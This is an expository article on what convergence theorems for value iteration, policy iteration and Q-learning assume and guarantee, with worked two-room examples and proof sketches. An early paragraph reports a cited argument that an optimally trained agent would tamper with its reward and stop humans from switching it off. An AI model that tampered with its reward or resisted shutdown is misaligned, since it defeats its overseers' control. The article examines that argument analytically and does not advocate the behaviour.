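# What convergence proofs for Q-learning, value iteration and policy iteration assume, and what they guarantee

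## What do value iteration, policy iteration and Q-learning compute, and what does convergence mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behavior to increase their total. Value iteration, policy iteration and Q-learning are three classical reinforcement learning algorithms. Each repeatedly updates a table of numbers that rate situations or actions. Mathematicians have proved a convergence theorem for each algorithm, showing that under certain conditions these updates bring the table to the ratings for the best possible behavior.

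The convergence theorems also matter to people who try to predict what trained AI systems will do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, argues that an agent trained on reward would have reason to tamper with it, that is, to change the process that produces or delivers the reward signal. According to the paper, training maximizes the sum of expected rewards from now to the end of time, and controlling the reward mechanism would yield the most reward, so the optimal policy includes taking control of it and keeping humans from switching the agent off. This argument applies to the trained agent only if training reaches the optimal policy or comes near it. The convergence theorems are the clearest case in which anyone has proved that it does, so people who expect agents to maximize reward cite them. Skeptics answer that the theorems' conditions fail in practice,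 or that an agent can reach an optimal policy without pursuing reward.

The field's vocabulary does not help explain what these algorithms compute. *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis (Ding, 2026), describes the subject's central idea as specifying "what the agent should want". The mathematical definitions refer to tables, policies and sums, not to wanting.

### States, rewards and values

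The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition rule:

P(s′ | s, a) = the probability that state s′ comes next after action a in state s

This formula omits earlier states and actions because the process is Markov, meaning that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. If the reward is random, r(s,a) is its mean.

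A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy assigns one action, π(s), to each state.

To compare policies, one needs a single number for an endless stream of rewards. The usual device is a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The stream r₀, r₁, r₂, … then counts for

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

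This sum is finite as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the reward is 1 at every step, the sum is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the expected discounted reward of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-value lets the agent choose its first action freely and follow π only afterwards:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), summing over all next states s′

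A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. It is not obvious that such a policy exists, since the best rule for one starting point might be a poor one for another. In a finite MDP one always does. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, add that it can be deterministic, and that policies which consult the whole history of the process do no better. Several policies may tie for optimal, but they all share the same values and Q-values, written V* and Q*. These satisfy the Bellman equation:

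Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q*(s′,b)

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Q* appears on both sides of the equation, so this is a set of simultaneous equations, one for each state-action pair. When γ is below 1, exactly one table solves them all. The right-hand side also defines the Bellman operator, which takes any table Q and computes a new one. Q* is its fixed point, the only table the operator leaves unchanged. A version for state values works the same way, with V*(s) equal to the largest Q*(s,a) over the actions a available in s.

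Every table of Q-values, accurate or not, has a greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest entry:

π(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s,a)

The greedy policy for Q* is optimal, so an agent that has Q* can look up an optimal action in each state without knowing the transition probabilities or planning ahead.

### An example with two rooms

In room A, an agent can work, which gives a reward of 1 and leaves it in A, or go through a door, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to room B. Work in room B gives a reward of 2 per step, and the room has no exit. The discount factor is 0.9.

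| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V*(B) | 2 / (1 − 0.9) | 20 |
| Q*(A, door) | 0 + 0.9 × 20 | 18 |
| Q*(A, work) | 1 + 0.9 × 18 | 17.2 |
| Working in A forever | 1 / (1 − 0.9) | 10 |

The optimal policy takes the door at once, so V*(A) is 18. The Q* entry for work is 17.2, the value of working for one step and then acting optimally, which means taking the door on the next step. This delay lowers the value by 0.8. Working forever brings only 10, which is the Q-value of work under the policy that always works.

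"Optimal" here means optimal for a given reward and discount factor. Taking the door is worth 2γ/(1 − γ) and staying in A forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), so taking the door is better only if γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.3, the optimal policy is to stay in A.

### The three algorithms

Value iteration starts from any table of state values and applies the Bellman operator again and again. One sweep replaces every entry:

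new V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

When the sweeps end, the algorithm returns the greedy policy for the last table. In the two-room example, starting from zeros, the first sweep gives 1 for A and 2 for B, and the second gives 1.9 and 3.8. With further sweeps, the entries keep rising toward 18 and 20.

Policy iteration keeps a complete policy and alternates between two steps. Evaluation computes the exact values of the current policy by solving a set of linear equations. Improvement replaces the policy with the greedy policy for those values. The algorithm stops when improvement leaves the policy unchanged. Suppose it starts with the policy that always chooses work. Evaluation gives 10 for room A and 20 for room B. In room A, the door is then worth 18 and work is worth 10, so the improved policy takes the door. After the next evaluation, the door is worth 18 and work is worth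 17.2, so the policy stays the same and the algorithm stops.

Value iteration and policy iteration are planning methods that need the transition probabilities and rewards as inputs. Given these, a computer can run either method without an agent acting in the environment.

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, needs only samples. The agent takes action a in state s, observes a reward r and a next state s′, and changes a single entry of its table:

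new Q(s,a) = (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α { r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) }

The step size α is the weight given to the new sample relative to the old entry. The expression in braces estimates the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using one observed reward and one observed next state in place of the averages. Suppose the entry for the door is 10, the entry for work in room B is 20, and α is 0.1. If the agent goes through the door and receives 0, the sample is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the entry for the door moves from 10 to 10.8. Every other entry stays the same, which makes the method tabular.

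### Four things that may converge

"Q-learning converges" can be a claim about the table, the greedy policy, the agent's behavior during learning or the reward it earns. The classical theorem is about the table. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that under their conditions every entry Q(s,a) tends to Q*(s,a) with probability 1. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, wrote a proof for finite MDPs in the proof language Lean, and a computer has checked it line by line. Zhang did this because published convergence proofs in this field have contained serious errors, including a main result about another algorithm that its authors later acknowledged in an erratum was wrong. Others had already formalized results on value iteration and policy iteration.

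The greedy policy can stop changing long before the table converges. After two sweeps of value iteration, the entry for room B is 3.8, less than a fifth of its true value. Yet the greedy policy already takes the door, which rates 3.42 against 2.71 for work, and further sweeps never change that choice. The table can also converge while the greedy policy keeps changing. At γ = 0.5, work and the door are both worth exactly 2, so tiny errors can keep switching the greedy choice between them even as the table approaches the right numbers. The value of the greedy policy still converges, since either choice is as good as the other. Belomestny and colleagues derive the convergence of that value from the convergence of the table. They also state that the greedy policy itself converges to π*, which can fail where two actions tie for best.

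The behavior policy chooses actions during learning, and it need not be the greedy policy. Zhang proves convergence for a behavior policy that stays fixed throughout, so the agent doesn't need to use its table to choose actions, and it behaves the same way at the end of learning as at the start, however good the table has become. Suppose an agent in room A works 99 times out of 100 and takes the door once. (Room B has no exit, so someone has to keep returning the agent to A.) With suitable step sizes, its table converges to Q*, with values of 18 for the door and 17.2 for work. The agent still works 99 times out of 100, and its policy is worth about 10.7 from room A.

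An agent that switches to the greedy policy still cannot recover the reward it lost while learning. Suppose it works in room A for its first 50 steps, then takes the door and behaves optimally from then on. Its discounted reward, counted from the first step, is 10.04, whereas it would have received 18 by following an optimal policy from the start. Researchers call this kind of loss from having to learn regret. A proof that the table converges does not put a useful limit on regret.

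### What "almost surely" promises

Value iteration is deterministic. If it starts from zeros, the error in the entry for room B after k sweeps is exactly 20 × 0.9^k, so we can calculate in advance that 50 sweeps leave an error of about 0.1.

Q-learning's results depend on which samples the agent happens to draw, so its theorem gives a weaker guarantee, almost sure convergence. This means that, with probability 1, every entry approaches its true value over an endless run of experience. Similarly, the share of heads in endless tosses of a fair coin tends to one half almost surely. A sequence of only tails is conceivable, but all the sequences in which the share does not tend to one half together have probability 0.

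So for any tolerance, say 0.1, a run of Q-learning will with probability 1 reach a step after which all entries stay within 0.1 of Q*. That step differs from run to run, and the theorem doesn't bound it, so a table can be badly wrong after a million steps without contradicting the theorem. Bounds on learning time exist, but they require separate proofs and further assumptions.

### The assumptions

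Watkins and Dayan set out the conditions under which Q-learning converges, and Ding restates the theorem in modern form. Value iteration and policy iteration share some of these conditions, but they don't need the ones about sampling because they start from a known model.

- A finite table: there are finitely many states and actions, and each pair has its own entry. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other ways of storing the values.
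- Infinite visitation: the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan call this the most important condition of their theorem.
- Suitable step sizes: for each entry, the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. These are the Robbins-Monro conditions, and a step size of 1/n at the nth visit to an entry satisfies them.
- Discounting or certain termination: either γ is below 1, or the process is sure to end sooner or later whatever the agent does.
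- Stationary Markov rewards: each reward comes from a distribution that depends only on the current state and action and never changes, and rewards cannot grow without limit. The transition probabilities must stay fixed as well.

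## Why do value iteration and policy iteration succeed when the environment is known?

When the transition probabilities are known, value iteration and policy iteration can compute exactly the averages that Q-learning has to estimate from samples. They can update every state in every sweep, so they don't need the infinite visitation assumption. They also don't need the Robbins-Monro conditions, because the averages have no sampling noise and each new value can replace the old one, which amounts to a step size of 1.

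The other conditions still apply, including γ below 1 (γ = 1 needs different arguments, which come later). The model must also be correct. If someone enters a reward of 1 for room B when the true reward is 2, both methods still converge, but to a policy that never leaves room A.

### Why repeated sweeps approach V*

Let T be the Bellman operator on state values, so that one sweep of value iteration turns a table V into TV. T is a contraction if, for any two tables U and V that differ by at most d in every state, TU and TV differ by at most γd in every state. *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* (Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, 2010) gives a short proof that T is a contraction, which is adapted to rewards below.

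Fix a state s and an action a. The two tables rate this action at r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′) and r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). The reward is the same in both and cancels, so the ratings differ by

γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) (U(s′) − V(s′))

The sum is a weighted average of differences no larger than d, so the ratings differ by at most γd.

T then takes the best rating in each state. Two maxima differ by at most the largest difference between their entries. To see why, suppose TU(s) is the larger of the two results, and let a be the best action according to U. The rating of a according to V cannot exceed TV(s), since TV(s) is the maximum. Therefore

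TU(s) − TV(s) ≤ (rating of a under U) − (rating of a under V) ≤ γd

The same argument works with U and V exchanged, which completes the proof. The cancellation in the first step requires fixed rewards and transition probabilities. If the reward changed between sweeps, there would be a remainder that discounting does not remove.

A contraction has exactly one fixed point (the Banach fixed-point theorem). Each sweep changes the table by at most γ times as much as the sweep before, so the changes add up to a finite total and the entries converge to a limit V̂, with TV̂ = V̂. Applying T to any two fixed points leaves the distance d between them unchanged, but it must also shrink that distance to at most γd, so d must be 0.

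So far, nothing connects V̂ with good behavior. Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020), in *CertRL*, supply the missing step. For any policy π, let T_π be the operator that uses π's action in each state instead of the best one. V^π is its fixed point. Since T picks the best action, TV^π is at least T_πV^π, which equals V^π. T is also monotone, meaning that raising entries in a table never lowers the result. Applying it again and again therefore gives

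V^π ≤ TV^π ≤ T²V^π ≤ … → V̂

so no policy is worth more than V̂ in any state. The greedy policy for V̂ reaches this ceiling. Call it g. Because g takes the best actions, T_gV̂ = TV̂ = V̂, and since V^g is the only fixed point of T_g, V^g equals V̂. A single policy is thus best from every starting state, and V̂ is V*.

### Counting the sweeps

T leaves V* unchanged, so each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. After k sweeps,

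largest error of V_k ≤ γ^k × largest error of V_0

In the two-room example, starting from zeros, the first three sweeps go like this:

| Sweep | Work in A | Door | New V(A) | New V(B) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 | 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 14.58 |

On the third sweep, the value of taking the door in room A exceeds the value of working. If all values start at zero, the values after k sweeps are the best discounted rewards obtainable in exactly k steps, as Vajjha and colleagues also prove. An agent with two steps left does better to stay in A and work twice, but with three steps left it gains by giving up the first reward to reach room B.

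The error in this example, 20 × 0.9^k, equals the bound, so the bound cannot be improved in general. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 73 sweeps. At γ = 0.99, room B is worth 200 and the error shrinks by only 1 percent per sweep, so reaching the same accuracy takes 986 sweeps.

A user who doesn't know V* cannot measure the error directly, and usually stops when a sweep changes every entry by less than some threshold. The contraction property guarantees that the error is then at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the last sweep. This factor is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. The error in the two-room example reaches the bound for both values, so a final change of just under 0.01 leaves an error of almost 0.09 at γ = 0.9 and almost 1 at γ = 0.99.

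The user mostly wants a policy, and its loss can also be bounded. Belomestny and colleagues report that if every entry is within ε of V*, the greedy policy loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with an optimal one. The only suboptimal deterministic policy in the two-room example loses 8 from room A, so the bound rules it out once ε falls below about 0.44, which happens on the 37th sweep. The greedy policy was already optimal after the second sweep. Worst-case bounds like this are often very loose for a particular MDP.

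### Why policy iteration cannot get stuck

Policy iteration needs a different argument, because it moves from policy to policy. Let π be the current policy and π′ the greedy policy for V^π. Following π′ for one step and π afterwards is at least as good as following π throughout, since π′ takes the best first action and π's own action was among the candidates. In symbols, T_π′V^π ≥ V^π. T_π′ is monotone too, so applying it to both sides shows that two steps of π′ followed by π are at least as good as one. Continuing in this way gives

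V^π ≤ T_π′V^π ≤ T_π′²V^π ≤ … → V^π′

By the policy improvement theorem, the new policy is at least as good as the old policy π in every state. If its first action is strictly better in some state, its value there is strictly higher. If no first action is strictly better in any state, then V^π = TV^π, and since T has only one fixed point, V^π is V*. A policy that no single change of action can improve is therefore optimal, so policy iteration cannot stop at a suboptimal policy.

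With n states and k actions in each, there are k^n deterministic policies. Each time policy iteration changes the policy, the value of at least one state rises and none falls. The algorithm therefore never returns to an earlier policy, and must stop.

In the two-room example, policy iteration switched from "always work" to taking the door in a single improvement. One improvement is still enough at γ = 0.99, where it raises the value from 100 to 198, while value iteration needed 986 sweeps to reach an accuracy of 0.01. However, each iteration of policy iteration takes more computation than a sweep, because evaluating a policy means solving n linear equations in n unknowns.

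At γ = 0.5, work and the door tie, so an implementation that switches to the other action at every tie would never stop. Hansen and colleagues avoid this by keeping the current action whenever it is among the best, and Vajjha and colleagues avoid it by stopping when the values no longer change.

*CertRL* is a library of proofs for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It covers the contraction property, the convergence of value iteration and the policy improvement theorem, for finite MDPs with γ below 1. Vajjha and colleagues found that much of the proof relies on one rule: if applying a monotone contraction to a table does not lower any entry, then every entry of the fixed point is at least as large as the matching entry in the table. Both chains of inequalities above are instances of this rule. The library's optimality theorem for endless processes compares only deterministic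 policies that stay the same at every step.

### How many iterations can policy iteration need?

Guaranteeing that policy iteration terminates in finitely many iterations means little when 100 states with two actions each allow 2^100 policies. *Improved bound on the worst case complexity of Policy Iteration (2014)* gives an upper bound of roughly k/(k − 1) × k^n/n iterations for n states and k actions per state, under any reward criterion, but for this example the bound is still about 2^100/50.

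A fixed discount factor changes the picture. Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration is then strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations grows no faster than some power of the numbers of states and actions, however large or precise the rewards are. Hansen and colleagues improved Ye's bound by a factor of n. If m is the total number of state-action pairs, they get at most

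(m + 1) × (1 + log_{1/γ}(n²/(1 − γ))) iterations

Their proof compares policy iteration with value iteration. If both start from the values of the same policy, k iterations of policy iteration do at least as well as k sweeps of value iteration, so the error of policy iteration also shrinks by a factor of γ each time. Any suboptimal policy along the way has at least one action so bad that every policy using it has an error of at least a certain size. After about log_{1/γ}(n²/(1 − γ)) further iterations, the error has fallen below that size, so no later policy can use that action. Each block of iterations therefore eliminates at least one of the m actions permanently. For the MDP with 100 states and two actions each, this bounds the number of iterations at about 22,000 for γ = 0.9 and 276,000 for γ = 0.99, instead of 2^100.

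As γ approaches 1, the bound grows without limit and policy iteration can become very slow. Fearnley (2010), in *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration*, constructed MDPs on which policy iteration needs exponentially many iterations to optimize total or average reward without discounting. Others extended the result to discounted MDPs whose γ approaches 1 as the number of states grows.

These examples relied on random transitions, but policy iteration can also be slow on deterministic MDPs. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes (2025)* listed as open a conjecture that the number of iterations never exceeds the number of state-action pairs. The worst case it constructed needed about a third of that number. Zhong and Ye (2026) refuted the conjecture in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*. They built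 deterministic MDPs in which successive policies represent the binary numbers in order, and two actions per state are enough in the discounted case. By their formula each binary digit takes 118 states, so an MDP with about 5,900 states can represent 50-digit binary numbers and make policy iteration take about 10^15 iterations.

The discount factor in this construction differs from 1 by less than 1/4^N, where N is the number of states, so the bounds of Ye and of Hansen and colleagues still hold. The difficulty comes from the algorithm rather than the MDPs, since Dantzig's rule, a variant of policy iteration, is strongly polynomial on deterministic discounted MDPs for every γ. Dantzig's rule changes the policy only in the state with the largest immediate improvement, then evaluates the new policy before making another change. Zhong and Ye attribute the gap to a lack of coordination in standard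 policy iteration, which changes all states at once. Each new action is the best one under the old values, but the changes in other states have already made those values out of date.

### What partial and out-of-order updates break

The proofs so far assume complete sweeps and complete evaluations. Large computations often don't meet these assumptions, for instance when several processors each update some of the states and run at different speeds.

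Value iteration can still converge when a program updates one entry at a time, in any order. Each update brings an entry to within γ times the largest current error of its optimal value, so once every entry has been updated, the largest error is at most γ times its earlier size. For convergence, *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration in Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2010) requires that the program update every entry infinitely often and that processors not keep using the same outdated values forever. Without full sweeps, value iteration therefore needs a condition much like infinite visitation, even when the model is known.

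Policy iteration is more sensitive to the order of updates. Bertsekas (2011), in *New Exact and Approximate Policy Iteration Methods in Dynamic Programming*, attributes this to the evaluation step, which applies T_π and so moves the table toward V^π instead of V*. Suppose the table for the two rooms already holds the optimal values, 18 and 20, but the stored policy for room A is still "work". An evaluation step lowers the entry for A to 17.2, the next lowers it to 16.48, and further steps take it toward 10. In this small MDP, the next improvement step corrects the problem. In 1993, Williams and Baird found MDPs in which it is never corrected. When the program evaluates and improves single states in an irregular order, values and policies can cycle forever. As Bertsekas and Yu stress, these counterexamples involve neither random noise nor delayed messages, so the order of the updates is enough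 to cause the failure.

Williams and Baird also proved that the method converges if the initial table V_0 and the initial policy π_0 satisfy V_0 ≤ T_π₀V_0, which means that a first evaluation step would not lower any entry. A table of zeros meets this condition whenever no reward is negative. Bertsekas and Yu removed the need for this condition by changing the evaluation step to limit how far it can move an entry beyond what value iteration would give.

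Optimistic policy iteration departs from the standard method in another way: it improves the policy without waiting for the evaluation to finish. In the version that Tsitsiklis (2002), in *On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration*, analyzed, each round runs the current greedy policy π from every state, records the discounted reward that follows, and moves each entry a small step toward the recorded number:

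new V(s) = (1 − α) V(s) + α (V^π(s) + noise)

The contraction argument fails here because a small change in the value table can cause a large change in V^π. When the table lists 20 for room B and 18.8 for room A, the greedy policy takes the door, and its value from A is 18. If the entry for A rises to 18.9, the greedy policy works forever, and its value from A drops to 10.

Tsitsiklis proved that the method still converges to V* with probability 1 under the Robbins-Monro conditions, provided that the program updates all states together or picks one uniformly at random. The proof uses monotonicity to show that the updates bring the table to a point where a Bellman sweep would lower no entry, up to a vanishing error. Williams and Baird had to assume nearly the same condition at the start. The proof requires every entry to move at the same rate. If the program picks states in an arbitrary order,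 the method can fail to converge even if every state is updated infinitely often. In 2020, Tsitsiklis published errata that closed gaps in two of the proofs and left the results intact.

Tsitsiklis called these results "quite fragile" and left open the case where the program picks states at random but some more often than others. *Scalar-Stepsize Nonuniform Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Chen, 2026) gives a counterexample to convergence for the version of this case in which all states share the same step size. In its MDP of three states and two actions, unequal update frequencies create a cycle that attracts the table. If each state instead has its own step size of 1/n at its nth update, rarely chosen states take larger steps, the rates even out, and Tsitsiklis's proof holds. *Optimistic Policy Iteration for MDPs with Acyclic Transient State Structure* (Lubars, Winnicki and colleagues,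 2021) proves convergence for a version that updates every state visited along the way, in MDPs where an agent that leaves a group of states can never return to it.

Tsitsiklis contrasts this fragility with tabular Q-learning, which converges even when updates come in an irregular order. Its samples estimate the result of applying the Bellman operator itself, so the average target contracts toward Q* whatever policy chooses the actions.

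## Why does Q-learning converge from samples alone?

Each Q-learning update uses a single sample, which can be far from the expected value. Suppose the door in room A opens only one time in ten and otherwise leaves the agent in A, with a reward of 0 either way. The best policy is now to keep working, so V*(A) = 10. Trying the door once and then working is worth 0.9 × (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10) = 9.9. Even if the table already holds these values, a sample for the door is 18 when it opens and 9 when it stays shut, never 9.9. A convergence proof has to show that these errors average out, even though every table entry they change affects later samples.

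### What Watkins and Dayan proved

The theorem of Watkins and Dayan covers tabular Q-learning in a finite MDP with γ below 1. Rewards may be random, but their absolute value never exceeds some number R. Let αᵢ(s,a) be the step size when the agent tries action a in state s for the ith time. If every step size is at least 0 and less than 1, and if the Robbins-Monro conditions hold for every pair,

Σᵢ αᵢ(s,a) = ∞ and Σᵢ αᵢ(s,a)² < ∞

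then, with probability 1, Q(s,a) tends to Q*(s,a) for every pair as the number of updates grows.

The first condition requires every state-action pair to be visited infinitely often, since finitely many learning rates below 1 cannot add up to infinity. Watkins and Dayan concede that this is a strong demand, but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a random environment with less. The trials don't have to form a continuous path, however, so a simulator can jump from any state to any other between updates.

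### The deck of cards

Their proof builds an artificial environment from the agent's past experience, which they call the action-replay process and explain as a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size of one update. The cards are stacked in order, from the newest at the top to a card with the initial Q-table at the bottom.

A player in state s who chooses action a discards cards from the top of the deck until reaching one that records both s and a. The player then flips a coin that lands heads with probability equal to that card's step size. On heads, the player collects the recorded reward, moves to the recorded next state and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps looking. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial table's entry for s and a, and the game ends.

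Here is a deck of three cards from the two rooms, with a step size of 0.5 and a table that starts at zero:

| Card | State and action | Reward | Next state | Entry after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (top) | B, work | 2 | B | 1.95 |
| 2 | A, door | 0 | B | 0.45 |
| 1 | B, work | 2 | B | 1 |

Suppose the player starts in room A and chooses the door. Card 3 is about room B, so the player discards it. Card 2 matches, and on heads the player moves to room B with only card 1 and the bottom card left. Working there pays 2 on heads and 0 on tails, so room B is worth 1 at this point. The door is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45, which matches its entry in the Q-learning table. Card 3 does not affect this value because the agent has not gone through the door since its second update of room B.

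The match is no accident. Compare the game with n cards to the game without the top card, and suppose that the table after n − 1 updates gives the optimal values for the smaller game. If the top card doesn't match the player's state and action, the player discards it and the value is the same in both games. Q-learning also left that entry alone. If the card does match, the player faces the smaller game with probability 1 − α, and with probability α collects r and plays on from s′. The optimal value is therefore

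(1 − α) Q(s,a) + α { r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) }

which is the Q-learning update. By induction, the table is optimal for the card game after every update, whatever the step sizes and however poorly the agent has explored. What remains to be proved is that the game comes to resemble the real environment.

The card game's rewards and transition probabilities approach the true ones because they are weighted averages of what the agent observed. For example, if the step size is 1/(i + 1) at the ith trial, a player with n matching cards replays each of them with probability 1/(n + 1) and reaches the bottom card with the same probability. Other step sizes give different weights, but a classical theorem guarantees that the averages still approach the true values if the step sizes meet the two conditions.

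The card game still differs from the real process in that it always ends, but discounting limits how much this matters. Rewards after the first m actions are worth at most γ^m × R/(1 − γ), so the game only needs to be accurate for m actions. A player who starts high in a tall deck is very unlikely to reach the bottom within m actions. The probability of passing over all the matching cards in a stretch of the deck is the product of their (1 − α), which is at most e^(−sum of their step sizes). Since the step sizes add up to infinity, a long enough stretch makes this probability as small as we like. Over those m actions, small errors in the rewards and probabilities cause an error in value that grows at most with the square of m. The optimal values of the game therefore tend to Q*, and so does the table.

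Watkins and Dayan also consider putting used cards back into the deck, so that the agent learns from each experience more than once. If the agent reuses the same experiences endlessly, the table becomes optimal for that sample instead of the environment, so the theorem needs a supply of fresh samples. For example, if the door that opens one time in ten happened to open twice in the first ten tries, endlessly replaying those tries would give the door a value of about 12.9 and work a value of about 12.6, wrongly ranking the door above work.

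*An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) is probably the most readable complete version of this argument, and it relies on only one outside theorem. It keeps the card game but replaces the last part of the argument. Its main inequality bounds the current error by γ times the largest error since some earlier time, plus terms for the game's remaining inaccuracy. Regehr and Ayoub apply this inequality repeatedly until the first term is negligible.

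The proof misstates the outside theorem it relies on, requiring only that all samples have the same mean, which is not enough. For example, if you toss a fair coin once and use the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails) as every sample, each sample has a mean of one half, but their average is 0 or 1. Each sample must have that mean given everything that came before it. This holds in Q-learning because the environment draws each next state afresh, so the proof is sound once the theorem is stated correctly.

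### A Bellman step plus noise

Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, object that the card game is specific to Q-learning and hides its connection to stochastic approximation, the general theory of solving equations with noisy measurements. They published a proof based on that theory at about the same time as Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*. Both start by rewriting the update. Let TQ be the table that the Bellman operator produces from Q. Then

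new Q(s,a) = (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α { TQ(s,a) + w }

where w = r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) − TQ(s,a)

The noise w is the difference between the sample and the exact Bellman update. When the table is correct, w for the unreliable door is 8.1 with probability 0.1 and −0.9 with probability 0.9, which averages to 0.

The sampling error always has mean 0, given the past and the current state and action, and Jaakkola and colleagues point out that this depends on storing Q-values. In the Bellman equation for Q-values, the maximum is inside the average over next states, so one sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of that average. In the equation for state values, the maximum is outside the average. Suppose each of two actions gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, independently of the other, and the process then ends. Both actions have a mean reward of 1, so the state's value is 1, but the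 larger of two sampled rewards averages 1.5. An algorithm that applied the maximum to raw samples would overestimate the state's value however long it ran.

The noise also stops having mean 0 if the program decides which samples to use after seeing them. If it records only the tries in which the unreliable door opens, every sample estimates 0.9 × 20, so the entry for the door tends to 18. The greedy policy then tries the door forever, which is worth about 9.5, although working is worth 10. Tsitsiklis rules this out by requiring the choice of entries and step sizes to depend only on what happened before the sample.

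### Why the older theory did not apply

Researchers had studied noisy iterations of this kind since the 1950s. A standard way to prove that they converge is to choose a smooth measure of the total error, such as the sum of squared errors, and show that it falls on average with each update. Tsitsiklis explains that this method fails for Q-learning because the Bellman operator is a contraction only when we measure a table by its largest error.

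In the original two-room example, where the door always opens, suppose the entry for the door is 0.5 too high, the entry for room B is 1 too high and the entry for work in A is correct. Moving all three entries a tenth of the way toward their Bellman updates, without noise, reduces the largest error from 1 to 0.99. But it raises the sum of squared errors from 1.25 to about 1.27, because the error in room B spreads to room A.

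The proof can't simply track the largest error instead, because noise can make that error grow on average. Suppose two entries are both 1 too high, the Bellman step would reduce both errors to 0.9, and each sample has independent noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability. After both entries are updated with step size α, the larger error is 1 + 0.9α with probability 3/4 and 1 − 1.1α with probability 1/4, which averages to 1 + 0.4α. Noise with mean 0 affects a sum of squares much less, because on average it adds only terms proportional to α², and these have a finite total.

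So a proof that tracks squared error can handle the noise but not the Bellman step, and one that tracks the largest error has the opposite problem. Tsitsiklis mentions another established method, which approximates the average course of the updates by a differential equation, but it would require the agent to visit each pair with a stable long-run frequency. Both new proofs instead separate the noise from the Bellman step and handle them differently.

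### Making the noise vanish

For each entry, keep a running total W of the noise alone. It starts at 0, and whenever Q-learning updates the entry,

new W = (1 − α) W + α w

If the step size is 1/n at the nth trial, W is the plain average of the noise so far. Belomestny and colleagues give a short proof that W tends to 0 for all step sizes that satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions. Because each w has mean 0 given the past, noise from different trials is uncorrelated and the variances add up. If the variance of w never exceeds C, the total noise still to come after the nth trial has a variance of at most

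C × (αₙ₊₁² + αₙ₊₂² + …)

This tends to 0 because the squares have a finite sum. Noise in the distant future is therefore too small to matter, and the factors 1 − α gradually shrink past noise toward 0.

With a constant step size, the squared steps add up to infinity and W never settles. At α = 0.1, the entry for the unreliable door keeps fluctuating around its correct value with a standard deviation of about 0.6, while the values of work and the door differ by only 0.1, so the greedy action would keep switching. This problem arises only when the samples are noisy. When the door in the two-room example always opens, the samples are exact and a constant step size of 1 works.

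Without the variance bound, Q-learning can also fail to converge. Suppose rewards have a finite mean, but the probability of a reward above x falls as x^(−1.5), so their variance is infinite. Step sizes of n^(−0.6) satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions. At the nth trial, the probability that the step size times the reward exceeds 1 is n^(−0.9). These probabilities add up to infinity, so rewards this large relative to the step size keep occurring forever and the entry cannot converge.

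Assuming a bound C on the noise variance needs justification, because the noise includes γ max_b Q(s′,b) and its variance therefore depends on how large the table's entries are. If rewards lie between −R and R, and all entries start between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), no update can take them outside that range. If rewards have finite variance but no upper limit, we must first prove that the entries stay bounded. Tsitsiklis does this by contradiction. He supposes that the entries grow without bound, and divides the noise by a scale that grows with them. The scaled noise has bounded variance, so its accumulated effect becomes negligible. Once the entries are large enough, the contraction outweighs the noise and they stop growing, which contradicts the supposition.

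Conditions like this are easily lost when one publication restates a theorem from another. In *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos*, Yang examined a well-known theorem on actor-critic learning, a family of methods that adjust a policy and a value estimate together. The version researchers commonly repeat omits a boundedness assumption and is false, because learning can diverge.

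### Shrinking the error round by round

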